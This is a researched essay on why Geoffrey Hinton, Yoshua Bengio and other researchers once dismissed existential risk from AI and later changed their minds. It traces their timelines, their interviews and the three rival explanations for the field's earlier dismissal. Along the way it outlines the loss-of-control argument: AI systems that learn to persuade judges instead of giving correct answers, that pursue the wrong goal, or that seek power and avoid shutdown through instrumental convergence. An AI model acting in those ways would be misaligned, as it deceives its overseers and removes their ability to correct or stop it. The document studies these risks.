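# Why Hinton, Bengio and other AI researchers say they once dismissed the risk from AI

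## What was dismissed, who changed their minds, and the rival explanations

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Through most of the 2010s, well-known AI researchers who discussed this risk in public tended to call it remote or the idea confused. In 2023 several of them changed their position. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, said that the danger was serious and explained why they hadn't thought so earlier. Here, "convert" means a researcher who once dismissed the risk, or set it aside, and later publicly called it serious. The term doesn't imply that the later view is right.

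Many able AI researchers agreed for years that the risk from AI did not deserve their time, and some of them now think they were wrong. They may have dismissed it because they weighed the evidence and misread it, because they followed their colleagues, or because they never really looked into it.

### The argument in outline

The worry is older than the methods that now dominate AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who helped found computing. The worry is mainly about loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims that people can no longer correct or stop.

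Machines may come to exceed human ability. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a blog post of May 2023, Bengio argues that the brain is a machine, so a machine can have human-level intelligence. He says a computer that learned as well as a person would then surpass people, because it could copy itself onto other computers, pool what the copies learned, and read far more than anyone can in a lifetime. Hinton made much the same point at a conference that month, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Hinton said that when one copy of a model learns something, all the copies know it, whereas a person who knows quantum mechanics has to teach it to the next person slowly and painfully.

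AI systems may have aims that differ from ours, because developers train them on examples and cannot fully predict the resulting behaviour. Researchers call a mismatch between a system's goals and its makers' intentions "misalignment", and Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it can arise. First, a developer may set a goal that only approximates the real one. In one experiment, feedback from human judges made AI systems better at convincing the judges that an answer was correct, but no better at finding correct answers. Second, a system may learn the wrong goal from its training. Researchers taught an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither failure harmed anyone, and the argument needs the further claim that such failures could persist in far more capable systems.

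People may then be unable to correct the machines. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a capable system has a reason to gain control and avoid shutdown. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts the result with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread.

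Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, also turned the outline into six premises about the years up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand the value of power, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
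4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing (say) more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

He gave each premise a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Their product was about 5 percent, an estimate he raised to over 10 percent in May 2022. A researcher who dismissed the risk in the 2010s could therefore have accepted the argument's logic and still thought its conclusion unlikely.

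Philosophers still dispute the argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) traces the leading defences of two of its premises, that safe systems are difficult to build and that some systems will seek power, to the idea that power serves most goals. If that idea is wrong, both defences are weaker. The dispute doesn't have to be settled to explain why researchers dismissed the argument when they did.

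### Deep learning and three of its founders

Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, uses a network of simple units in layers, each layer passing numbers to the next. Programmers show the network examples rather than writing rules for it, measure its errors, and let an algorithm adjust the strength of the connections between units until the errors shrink. A large language model is a very big network of this kind. Developers train it first to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text and then, in further rounds, to give useful answers. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made such models familiar to the public, and the more capable GPT-4 followed in March 2023.

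Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to the Nobel Prize. They won it for breakthroughs that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing", according to the citation in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019). According to Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*, Hinton helped develop backpropagation, the algorithm that carries the error at a network's output back through its layers so that the network can improve. LeCun developed a type of network suited to images and speech. Bengio found a way to represent words as patterns of activity, which helped machines translate. At the time of the award, Hinton divided his time between the University of Toronto and Google, Bengio directed the Montreal institute Mila, and LeCun was chief AI scientist at Facebook, now Meta.

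Neural networks were in disrepute when Hinton began graduate work in 1972, and he told Communications of the ACM that people thought he was "just completely crazy". They gained wide acceptance only in 2012, when he and two students won an image-recognition contest by a large margin. Researchers like Hinton had held out against majority opinion for decades and turned out to be right, so conformity is a less obvious explanation for why they dismissed the risk than it would be for a graduate student looking for a job. But their life's work had just begun to succeed, which made it an awkward time to ask whether that success might be dangerous.

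### Overpopulation on Mars

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already set out the argument at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had taken up the warning. Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known reply. In the interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, which Robohub carried on 27 February 2015, he said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He hoped that people would have colonised Mars in hundreds of years, and said that crowding there might then be a real problem, but that working on it now was not productive.

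Ng used the comparison again at a San Francisco conference in March 2016, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, and once more in remarks that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) published. It is a claim about timelines, meaning people's estimates of when AI will match or exceed human ability across most tasks, and about what anyone could usefully do so far ahead. Someone could accept all three steps of the risk argument and still agree with Ng if they thought the machines were centuries away.

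### The spring of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the first of that spring's public appeals, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter is dated 22 March but became public in the last days of the month. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Bengio co-signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 signatories that day, and the total later passed 31,000.

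That total is a rough measure of opinion. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) records that the institute's staff wrote the text after consulting experts, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Other signatories first saw the text when asked to sign it, and not all of them agreed with every part. Pranksters also added some false names early on.

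Hinton did not sign in March. On 1 May the *New York Times* published an interview in which he explained that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) quotes him as saying that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it, so his decision not to sign did not mean he was indifferent. He had also shortened his timeline from 20–50 years to 20 or less.

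On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories on the day. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leader from Meta had signed. The statement does not specify how AI might cause extinction. People could sign it because they feared terrorists with AI-designed viruses or because they feared loss of control, so a signature alone does not show which argument had persuaded the signer.

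LeCun, then at Meta, did not change his mind in 2023. Eleanor Pringle reported in Fortune on 31 May that he saw no point in regulating research and development. She also cited an article he had co-written four years earlier, in which he argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Believers in instrumental convergence reply that an AI would not need such a drive to seek control, only a goal that control would serve. LeCun has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, which, according to Smith (2025), aims to build AI that understands the physical world. He is a useful comparison for the rest of the inquiry because he worked in the same field as the converts, shared their prize and had most of the same evidence.

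### Three explanations

The first explanation is that researchers judged the evidence for themselves, without giving weight to what their colleagues concluded. On this account, the field dismissed the risk because the evidence at the time supported that view, and those who changed their minds did so when the evidence changed. Ng's 2015 interview includes an example of such independent judgment. He pointed out that translation software had read far more parallel English and Chinese text than any human could, yet still translated much worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He inferred that human learning must work very differently and that human-level AI would need new ideas.

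Another possible explanation is that researchers followed one another, which can happen in several ways that are easy to confuse. In an information cascade, which economists have modelled formally, people reasonably copy earlier choices because others may know something they don't. But they stop using their own evidence, so a large agreement ends up resting on very little information. In reputational herding, people voice the common view to avoid losing esteem, funding or a job. In pluralistic ignorance, many people privately doubt a view, but each believes that the others hold it. There is a trace of following others in Ng's interview, where he cited the opinion of "most of the people I talk to" on whether AI was heading towards consciousness.

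The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* fits this account. Its preamble says that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share that concern. Under pluralistic ignorance, people lack this common knowledge. But the preamble is weak evidence about the decade before, because campaigners wrote it in 2023, about 2023, to describe the need for their own campaign.

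The remaining possibility is that most researchers had not examined the argument. They had experiments to run, the danger seemed far off, and no one asked them to work through it. Some may also have avoided it through motivated reasoning, which means accepting weak arguments for a conclusion because the alternative is unwelcome. Few researchers would want to conclude that their own work may endanger everyone. Much of what Ng denied in his interview was that software would "turn evil" or become sentient, and the risk argument requires neither. He may not have examined the argument, but it is equally possible that he was answering the version then in the newspapers.

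How much evidence the old consensus provided depends on which of these explanations is right. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher who studies the question independently gets it right seven times in ten. One such verdict of "no serious danger" should multiply the odds of there being no serious danger by 7/3, or about 2.3. Ten independent verdicts should multiply them by (7/3)^10, or roughly 4,800. If nine of the ten researchers just repeated the first one's verdict, all ten together should multiply the odds by only 2.3. If none of them studied the question, their agreement is not evidence, however eminent they are. The same arithmetic applies to the signatures on the 2023 statement.

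Researchers who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake. Ten of them may draw the same inference from the same clumsy translation software, and if the inference is bad, all ten will be wrong. This is correlated error, a mistake that many people share because they rely on the same evidence or assumptions. Even if every researcher judged the risk for themselves, their consensus could still have deserved little trust.

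The pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement all came within about nine weeks in 2023, and within three months of GPT-4's release. That timing could reflect researchers following one another or responding to the same new evidence. Telling these explanations apart requires testimony, but most of it is retrospective, and people who have changed their minds may misremember their old view or tidy up their reasons for it. Interviews, emails, signatures and papers from when they held the earlier view provide a check. The check is imperfect, because a researcher who was following colleagues in 2015 would still have sounded sincere in interviews.

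## Geoffrey Hinton's account, set against what he said before 2023

Hinton explained his change of mind in several interviews in early May 2023, beginning with the *New York Times*, and has repeated the explanation with small variations since. It starts with his estimate of when machines would become smarter than humans. In remarks reprinted in TechSpot's *Artificial intelligence pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google over risks of emerging tech*, he said that "a few people" had believed this could happen, but that most people, including him, thought it was way off. He had thought it was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". He told *MIT Technology Review* that he had "suddenly switched" his views and now thought machines were very close to that point, as Fortune (2023) reported. By late 2023 his estimate was five to 20 years, according to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*.

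Hinton gave three reasons for changing his mind about the risk from AI: chatbots seemed to understand language, digital copies of a model can share what they learn, and their learning algorithm may be better than the brain's.

### Chatbots that got the joke

According to *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023), Hinton had told people for years that it would be a long time before AI could explain why a joke was funny. Then he answered an interview request from Fox News with "Fox News is an oxy moron", and asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It replied that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. Hinton pointed out the space before "moron", and was astonished when ChatGPT added that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin.

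Hinton also argues that training a network to predict the next word really well forces it to understand, because nobody can predict that well without understanding the words before it. Critics call language models glorified autocomplete, but old autocomplete programs worked differently, he told Zhao (2025) in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. They kept a table of common phrases, so that "fish and" produced "chips". A modern network instead turns each word into a long list of numbers that represent features of its meaning, and learns how those features interact.

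The joke probably illustrates his change of mind better than it explains it. Rothman gives no date for it, and Fox News seems likelier to have asked Hinton to talk about AI after he had begun giving interviews about the danger. Hinton has also told a similar story about a different model, Google's PaLM. And he already believed that chatbots understood language in January 2023, when he showed no alarm in public, so being impressed by them had not been enough to frighten him. In On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, an interview from that month, he described ChatGPT's account of losing a sock in the dryer, written in the style of the Declaration of Independence. It said that socks are endowed with certain inalienable rights "by their manufacturer". Hinton argued that ChatGPT must have understood that a manufacturer is to a sock what God is to a person, and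 he was happy to call this intuitive thinking.

### How copies share what they learn

Hinton traces much of the rest to a research project that went badly. In his last years at Google he was trying to build AI that used far less electricity, with hardware more like a brain. An ordinary neural network stores its connection strengths, or weights, as numbers in a computer's memory, but in Hinton's design they would be physical properties of the chip. He told Rothman that this could cut the power needed from a megawatt to thirty watts. But nobody could copy the weights from one chip to another. Each machine "would have to go to school", and its knowledge would vanish when someone took it apart, which is why he called the approach "mortal computing".

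Hinton had set out to improve digital AI by imitating the brain, but he told Toronto Life that his AI got worse as it became more like one. It used less power, but it passed on knowledge slowly, as a teacher does. He learned from this how much digital machines gain from being different from brains.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of one network on 10,000 computers, the number Hinton used in January 2023, and all the copies start with the same weights. Each copy is trained on a different portion of the data, and backpropagation calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each connection's weight would reduce the errors on that portion. The computers then average the proposed changes and apply the average to every copy. The copies still have identical weights, and each has learned from all 10,000 portions although it was trained directly on only one.

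This depends on the copies being identical. Each weight does the same job in every copy, so a change that helps one can help them all. No two human brains are wired the same way, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's brain, even if someone could read them out. People have to share what they know through language instead.

Hinton's example network has a trillion weights. If each takes up 16 bits of memory, one full exchange carries 16 trillion bits. If each word in a sentence is chosen from about a thousand plausible candidates, it carries about ten bits, so a twenty-word sentence carries about 200. One exchange therefore carries as much as about 80 billion sentences, which would take more than 12,000 years to say at one every five seconds without a break. This overstates the machines' advantage, since many of the changes to the weights are tiny or redundant,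 and a good sentence draws on a great deal that the listener already knows. But even if the estimate is a million times too high, each exchange still carries as much as 80,000 sentences.

Digital knowledge also survives the machine that holds it, because anyone who has stored the weights can run them on another computer. Hinton told Rothman that this combination of immortality and copying was a reason to worry about digital intelligence taking over from biological intelligence, and Bengio uses the same argument. The argument addresses how capable machines could become, but not what they would try to do. For that, Hinton relies on instrumental convergence, and expects a system that can set its own subgoals to make gaining more control one of them.

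Hinton had held parts of the sharing argument for years. He told Martin Ford in *Architects of Intelligence*, a 2018 book of conversations with AI researchers, that there was "no way that you can give me your connection strengths". He also said that very advanced AI would have to consist of communities of systems, because a community can take in much more data than any single system. But he compared those communities to human culture, in which people pass on what they have learned by giving one another examples. By January 2023 he had the whole argument. He told On the Media that computers could share a trillion weights while people had only the bottleneck of language, and he agreed with the presenter that computers were in effect telepathic. He didn't describe any of this as a danger. In the following weeks he seems to have added the conclusion that machines with this advantage might overtake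 people soon.

### Better than the brain

Hinton told Toronto Life that for about fifty years he had expected the brain to stay ahead of AI for the foreseeable future. MIT Sloan reported that he said the same in a talk in May 2023. In the *Times* interview, quoted in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, he suggested that what goes on in these systems may be "actually a lot better" than what goes on in the brain.

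One argument for this is that if a network holds more knowledge than the brain in fewer connections, its method of setting those connections may be better. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. TIME reported in 2023 that AI systems might reach that number in less than five years, so systems then had fewer. Yet Hinton told the BBC, in an interview that IFLScience summarised, that AI was already far ahead of people in general knowledge, though still behind them in reasoning.

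An obvious objection is that a network may know more simply because it has read more, which Ng's 2015 point about translation software already implied. People still looked better in 2023 at learning from a few examples, and LeCun told Rothman that any teenager can learn to drive in twenty hours of practice. Hinton and LeCun knew the same facts, but Hinton gave more weight to how much a network can hold, and LeCun to how little experience a person needs.

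Hinton's remarks to Ford in 2018 confirm that he did admire the brain and assumed that engineers had something to learn from its method. He said that the brain might not use backpropagation, and that if it didn't, whatever it did use "would be an interesting candidate for artificial systems". Five years later he suspected that backpropagation was better than the brain's method.

### The Royal Society, 2015

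The most revealing early evidence comes from a conference at the Royal Society in London. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a *New Yorker* profile of Nick Bostrom, describes the event. Hinton, by then at Google, gave the keynote. Bostrom had spoken earlier and had complained to a member of the audience that people thought either that controlling AI was probably hopeless or that the problem would solve itself. Both views, he said, implied that nobody had to make any effort now.

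As the conference wound down, Khatchadourian found Hinton and Bostrom talking. Hinton did not expect AI to arrive for decades. "No sooner than 2070," he said, and then, "I am in the camp that is hopeless." The word "camp" may have echoed Bostrom's complaint, but Hinton meant something different by "hopeless". When Bostrom asked whether he thought AI would not be a cause for good, Hinton answered that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give "the usual arguments", but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He was alluding to Robert Oppenheimer's remark about the atomic bomb that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it. People had already been asking Hinton how he could work on something potentially dangerous, and he used to answer by paraphrasing that line.

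Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether AI could be controlled. Hinton said that was like asking whether a child can control his parents. A baby can control its mother because she is biologically wired for it, he said, but less intelligent things have no "good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones. He seemed about to say more when another scientist called everyone away for drinks.

That answer already contained much of what he would say eight years later, in 2023. In December 2025 he told Zhao that the safest course was to build AI that cares about people as a mother cares for her infant. He said that a baby controlling its mother was the only example of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and that he had held this view for only a few months. The proposal may well have been new, but he had used the same comparison, with the baby as the exception, a decade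 before.

### From 2018 to January 2023

Ford asked Hinton when a machine might hold its own in a two-hour conversation, a stricter version of Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a person. Hinton thought it would probably take between 10 and 100 years, with only "a very small probability" of it happening before the end of the next decade. He thought there was also a big probability that something else would wipe out humanity within the century. He considered global nuclear war and a disgruntled graduate student with an engineered virus much bigger threats than AI, and said people should worry about those, "not ultra-intelligent systems".

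This is a dismissal, and a more definite one than anything he said at the Royal Society. Its logic is that if the machines may be a century away and a pandemic could start next year, the pandemic comes first. When Ford pointed out that Demis Hassabis expected to build the kind of general system that Hinton doubted, Hinton replied that he and Hassabis had different predictions about the future.

In January 2023 Brooke Gladstone, the presenter of On the Media, asked Hinton whether any uses of AI concerned him, and he named autonomous lethal weapons. When she asked for something subtler, he said that he was hesitant to predict beyond about five years, and went on to talk about protein structures and better weather forecasts. She then raised the idea that AI might transform what it means to be human, and he said he expected "some kind of symbiosis" that would make people far more competent. When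 she asked what it might ultimately mean for how people live, he said that this was beyond five years and that he had no idea.

| When he spoke | Source | What he expected |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Khatchadourian | AI "no sooner than 2070", so at least 55 years away |
| 2018 | Ford | Two hours of human-level conversation in 10 to 100 years |
| January 2023 | On the Media | Hesitant to predict beyond about five years |
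| May 2023, looking back | TechSpot | Had thought it 30 to 50 years away, or longer |
| Late 2023 | Toronto Life | AI smarter than people in perhaps five to 20 years |

These answers are about slightly different things, since conversing like a person is easier than being smarter than one. Hinton's recollections of his old estimate also vary. In the spring of 2023 he gave it as 20 to 50 years in one interview and 30 to 50 or longer in another. He thinks that human memory invents details but gets the gist right. The gist of his own recollection is right, because he did believe that the machines were decades away and said so at the time.

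He also had good reason to drop the belief, whatever his colleagues thought, because his forecast had failed badly. In 2018 he had given a very small probability to a machine passing a long Turing test before the end of the next decade. By 2023 it seemed to him that machines were passing the Turing test for the first time, although nobody had given them Ford's two-hour version.

Hinton's old forecast rested partly on an assumption about hardware that, by his account, everyone shared. He told Rothman that people had thought computers might get a thousand times faster, but not a billion times. He calculated that the best AI hardware of 2023 could do in under a second what a fast research computer would have done running from 1985 until 2023. Thirty-eight years is about 1.2 billion seconds, so the machines had become more than a billion times faster. If the whole field made the same guess about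 hardware, researchers' errors were correlated.

### What the account leaves out

Hinton's explanation in 2023 was mostly that he had thought the danger was far away and then saw that it was near. That is accurate, but it could give the false impression that he had never thought about control. In 2015, on the way to a drinks reception, he said in a couple of sentences that he doubted people could control something cleverer than themselves. As far as his interviews show, he did not pursue that doubt, and in 2018 he was telling people to worry about other things.

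When Hinton talked about the dangers of AI before 2023, he talked mainly about how people would use it. In 2015 he said that political systems would use it to terrorise people. In 2018 he told Ford that whether the rewards outweighed the downsides depended on social systems, not technology, and he worried about weapons and the manipulation of voters. In January 2023 he said that AI would all be good "in a sensible society", but that it wasn't clear everything would be good in ours. He still has these worries, and told Zhao in 2025 that misuse was the more urgent problem. But in 2023 his central concern became that the machines might take over by themselves, which he had previously mentioned only in passing. His shorter timeline does explain that change.

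In later interviews, Hinton said more about what he got wrong. He told Zhao that he had not expected AI to move so fast, and that people may not have time to work out how to live safely with something smarter than they are. He distinguished guilty regret, which comes from doing something you know at the time is wrong, from hindsight regret, which comes from learning later how things turned out. He said he had no guilty regret, because when he started he believed AI would mostly do good, and that with the same knowledge he would make the same choices again.

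That fits the beginning of his career. In the 1980s neural networks could do nothing better than a child could, and when he saw *The Terminator* he was pleased that its world-destroying AI was a neural network, because the film made the technology look promising. It fits 2015 less well, when he told Bostrom that he expected governments to terrorise people with AI and that he carried on because the prospect of discovery was too sweet. He could expect others to misuse AI without believing it wrong to invent it, and in 2018 he still hoped that the benefits would be larger than the harms. Still, "mostly do good" is much more optimistic than what he told Bostrom.

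The science writer Robert Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, thinks Hinton took decades to fully appreciate the technology's implications. He compares the enthusiast he met in 1983 with the worried man of today, and doubts that even Hinton saw then where neural networks would lead. But by 2015 Hinton had seen at least one of the implications and had not acted on it.

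None of the three explanations for the field's dismissal therefore fits Hinton well. He formed his own view of how fast AI would advance and was unbothered that Hassabis disagreed, so he doesn't look like someone who followed his colleagues. He had considered the question of control, though apparently not for long. He also showed little sign of motivated reasoning at the Royal Society, where he declined to use several comforting arguments available to him. He accepted the unwelcome conclusion and kept working, which was easy to do while he believed advanced AI was a long way off.

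### Whether Google kept him quiet

Hinton joined Google in 2013, when it bought his company, and stayed for ten years. If he had been hiding his fears to protect his employer, his public statements from that decade would be weak evidence of what he believed.

There is some evidence that Hinton held back. The original *Times* article, *'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* (Metz, 2023), reported that he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. The same day, Hinton objected to what he took to be the article's implication that he had left to attack Google. He tweeted that he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had acted very responsibly. The tweet implies that he did consider the impact on Google while he worked there. *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton Departs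 Google* (TechPowerUp, 2023) reports that he also told the BBC his good opinion of Google would be more credible once he no longer worked there.

The timing of his worry suggests the same thing. On the day the *Times* published the interview, he told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had been unable to sleep for months. If "months" means at least two, he was losing sleep by the beginning of March. Either he became frightened within a few weeks of the *On the Media* interview in January, or he was already uneasy and chose to talk about weapons and the weather when Gladstone asked what concerned him. His five-year rule would have been a convenient way to avoid the subject, though he might also have adopted it honestly because his forecasts had just failed.

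But Hinton did say alarming things about AI while he worked for Google. He was an employee there when he told a *New Yorker* reporter that clever things tend not to stay under the control of stupider ones, and a vice president when he told Ford that AI needed "lots of regulation". Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* recounts that in March 2023, while still at Google, he told CBS it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity.

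His departure was also less of a sacrifice than headlines implied. He told Zhao that he had always planned to retire at 75 and was leaving anyway, and that he timed his exit so that he could speak freely to the *Times* on 1 May. He had already told the BBC in 2023 that at 75 it was time to retire, so he did not come up with this explanation later. By then he had little to lose by dissenting, though Aaron Brindle, who had long handled his press relations at Google, warned him before he went public that siding with the prophets of doom might overshadow his other achievements. Hinton told Toronto Life that the best thing to do with a good reputation is to squander it, because you can't take it with you when you're dead. A younger researcher who still had to fund a laboratory might have found Brindle's advice harder to ignore.

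Hinton may have had two reasons for refusing to sign the pause letter. Metz mentions the refusal alongside Hinton's reluctance to criticise companies, and Hinton told Rothman that China would not stop developing AI for six months.

Working at Google probably delayed Hinton's warning by some weeks or months, and he had already changed his mind before he spoke freely on 1 May 2023. His job there can't explain why he had long thought advanced AI was far off. He already believed this during his three decades as a professor in Toronto, when he thought his work might bear fruit in a century, after his death.

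## Yoshua Bengio's account, set against what he said before 2023

Bengio had no employer like Google to protect, having stayed at the University of Montreal when many colleagues left for technology companies. He first spoke publicly about the danger in March 2023, some weeks before Hinton, and told TIME later that year that the two of them had reached much the same conclusion "without talking to each other". He has since explained his earlier attitude more fully than Hinton has, and he blames himself more. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), he tried to work out why he and colleagues he respects disagree so sharply about the risk, using himself as the main example.

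### The reasons in the 2023 essay

Bengio writes that he had thought human-level AI was plausible but "decades to centuries away", and that the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He therefore concluded that people would enjoy many benefits of AI well before it became dangerous, and that it was difficult to design safety mechanisms in advance because the eventual machines would probably work quite differently from current ones. He thought it was good that some people studied AI safety, and he was content to leave it to them.

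Both conclusions depend on the forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. If it may be only a few years away, the benefits have little time to arrive first, and the dangerous machines will probably resemble the ones researchers already have. That helps explain how Bengio could give up a long-held position in a few months.

Neither conclusion was very secure, even if the forecast was right. The point about benefits is a reason to keep building AI for now. It is irrelevant to how bad the danger will be when it comes, and it assumes that people will notice when they are getting close and will be able to stop. In the TED talk *The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, Bengio (2025) said that nobody paused after the 2023 letter.

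The claim that safety work was premature fits badly with what he told Ford in 2018. He said deep learning was not enough for human-level AI, but that many of its concepts were "here to stay". He expected researchers to reach human-level AI with neural networks that had new architectures and training methods. If he was right, researchers could have started studying how to control neural networks straight away.

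He adds in the essay that these arguments were common among AI researchers, and still are. He doesn't say that he got them from colleagues, though he did borrow at least one comparison. When Ford asked how far away human-level AI was, Bengio repeated LeCun's image, which he credited to him, of researchers who climb a hill and see more hills behind it as they near the top. He used it again in June 2019, in *Interview with Yoshua Bengio, Pioneer of AI* (Takahashi, 2019), published on a Harvard blog. But he doesn't sound like someone who took his forecasts from others. In the same interview, he flatly disagreed with a Cambridge professor who considered artificial general intelligence an illusion created by science fiction. He also asked "How does he know?" when Takahashi mentioned a DeepMind researcher who expected it in 20 or 30 years.

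Bengio also writes in the essay that he went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to misuse and catastrophe. People want to believe that they are good and that their work is useful, he says, so they brush painful thoughts aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. This is motivated reasoning, and it casts doubt on the other explanations he lists. His belief that human-level AI was far away may have been a forecasting error based on the evidence, or it may have been partly an excuse to carry on, and he would have said the same thing to an interviewer in either case.

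### Russell's book

By 2019, Bengio had read and evaluated a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which Stuart Russell explains how people could lose control of a superhuman AI whose behaviour doesn't match their intentions. Bengio writes that he understood the argument intellectually but had not digested what it meant for him and his career. He still believed AI research was on a good course and needed only some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

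A leading researcher made the case at book length. Bengio followed the argument and reports no flaw in it, but he went on as before. This was a strong test of whether argument alone would persuade him, and it did not. Three years later, a chatbot changed his mind within months.

Bengio may have been consistent, since someone could accept Russell's argument and still agree with Ng that the problem was too remote to work on. He described his change of mind in roughly these terms to the journalist Garrison Lovely in the autumn of 2023. According to Lovely's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, the book made it "dawn" on him that the control problem was not so easy. Then the chatbot shortened his timeline, and "one plus one equals two", so it apparently took both to change his mind.

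This defence works only if Bengio was confident that the machines were far away, and in 2019 he said that he wasn't. "It could be ten years, it could be 100 years," he told Takahashi. He gave no probabilities, but if they are spread evenly across that range, the chance of human-level AI within 20 years is one in nine. That seems high enough to justify more than leaving the problem to a few specialists, at least for someone who had understood Russell.

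In his essay, Bengio draws an analogy with a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, quoting Szilard's account. Fermi, who put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10 percent, thought the conservative thing was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio argues that scientists should avoid claims they can't support, but that people making decisions should still guard against the dangers those claims describe. In 2019, he still thought about AI risk the way Fermi had thought about the chain reaction, as a possibility to play down.

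Besides reading the book, Bengio joined a public Facebook debate between LeCun, Russell and others about whether AI systems would seek power. The debate took place after LeCun posted his 2019 article on why nobody should fear the Terminator. The person who archived the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* gave Bengio particular credit for facilitating it.

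### The hunt for ChatGPT's failures

Bengio writes that when ChatGPT came out, his immediate reaction was to look for its failures. He found some odd cases in which it produced incoherent text, and took them as a sign that it was still a long way from slow, deliberate reasoning, which psychologists call system 2. He had been trying for years to give neural networks system 2 abilities, so he naturally looked for this weakness, and finding it let him keep his old timeline a little longer.

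Within a month or two he was more and more impressed. ChatGPT still made things up and contradicted itself, but he came to think that the best systems had mostly mastered language. In January 2016 he had told Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, that he would say a machine understood language when it could read a paragraph and answer any question about it reasonably, as a person would. "We are still far from that," he said. By early 2023 anyone could run that test by pasting a paragraph into ChatGPT and asking questions about it.

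In a podcast from ACM (2024), computing's main professional society, Bengio said he had expected AI to take at least ten years, or several decades, to master language. He explained that researchers already knew a network's accuracy at predicting the next word improved along a straight line as they added data and computing power. They could forecast the next score, but they had no theory of what a given score would mean for someone talking to the system. Bengio did not foresee that better next-word prediction would lead to mastery of language. He pointed out that Hinton was just as surprised, even though Hinton worked at Google, which was developing very similar models. Their errors look correlated, since both men had the same measurements and the same gap in their understanding.

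GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and Bengio thought its progress in reasoning was apparent. Yet OpenAI had probably kept much the same underlying design and used more computing power and longer training on more or better data. This challenged the argument in Bengio's own papers that such systems lacked some ingredient for reasoning. For more than two years, he had also been working on a new way to train large networks that might supply what was missing. If scale was closing part of the gap and his method could close the rest, human-level AI might not be far off. He now estimated, with 90 percent confidence, that it would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

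That leaves at most a 10 percent chance that it will take longer than 20 years. Spreading the 2019 range evenly, as before, puts the earlier chance at about 89 percent. Bengio had good reason to change his estimate a lot, since a specific prediction of his had failed and his own research was relevant to the remaining obstacles. It is less clear why he became so precise. In 2019 he had said that nobody could know the date, because there might be ten more big challenges that researchers couldn't yet see. ChatGPT showed that one large obstacle was smaller than he had thought, but not how many others there were.

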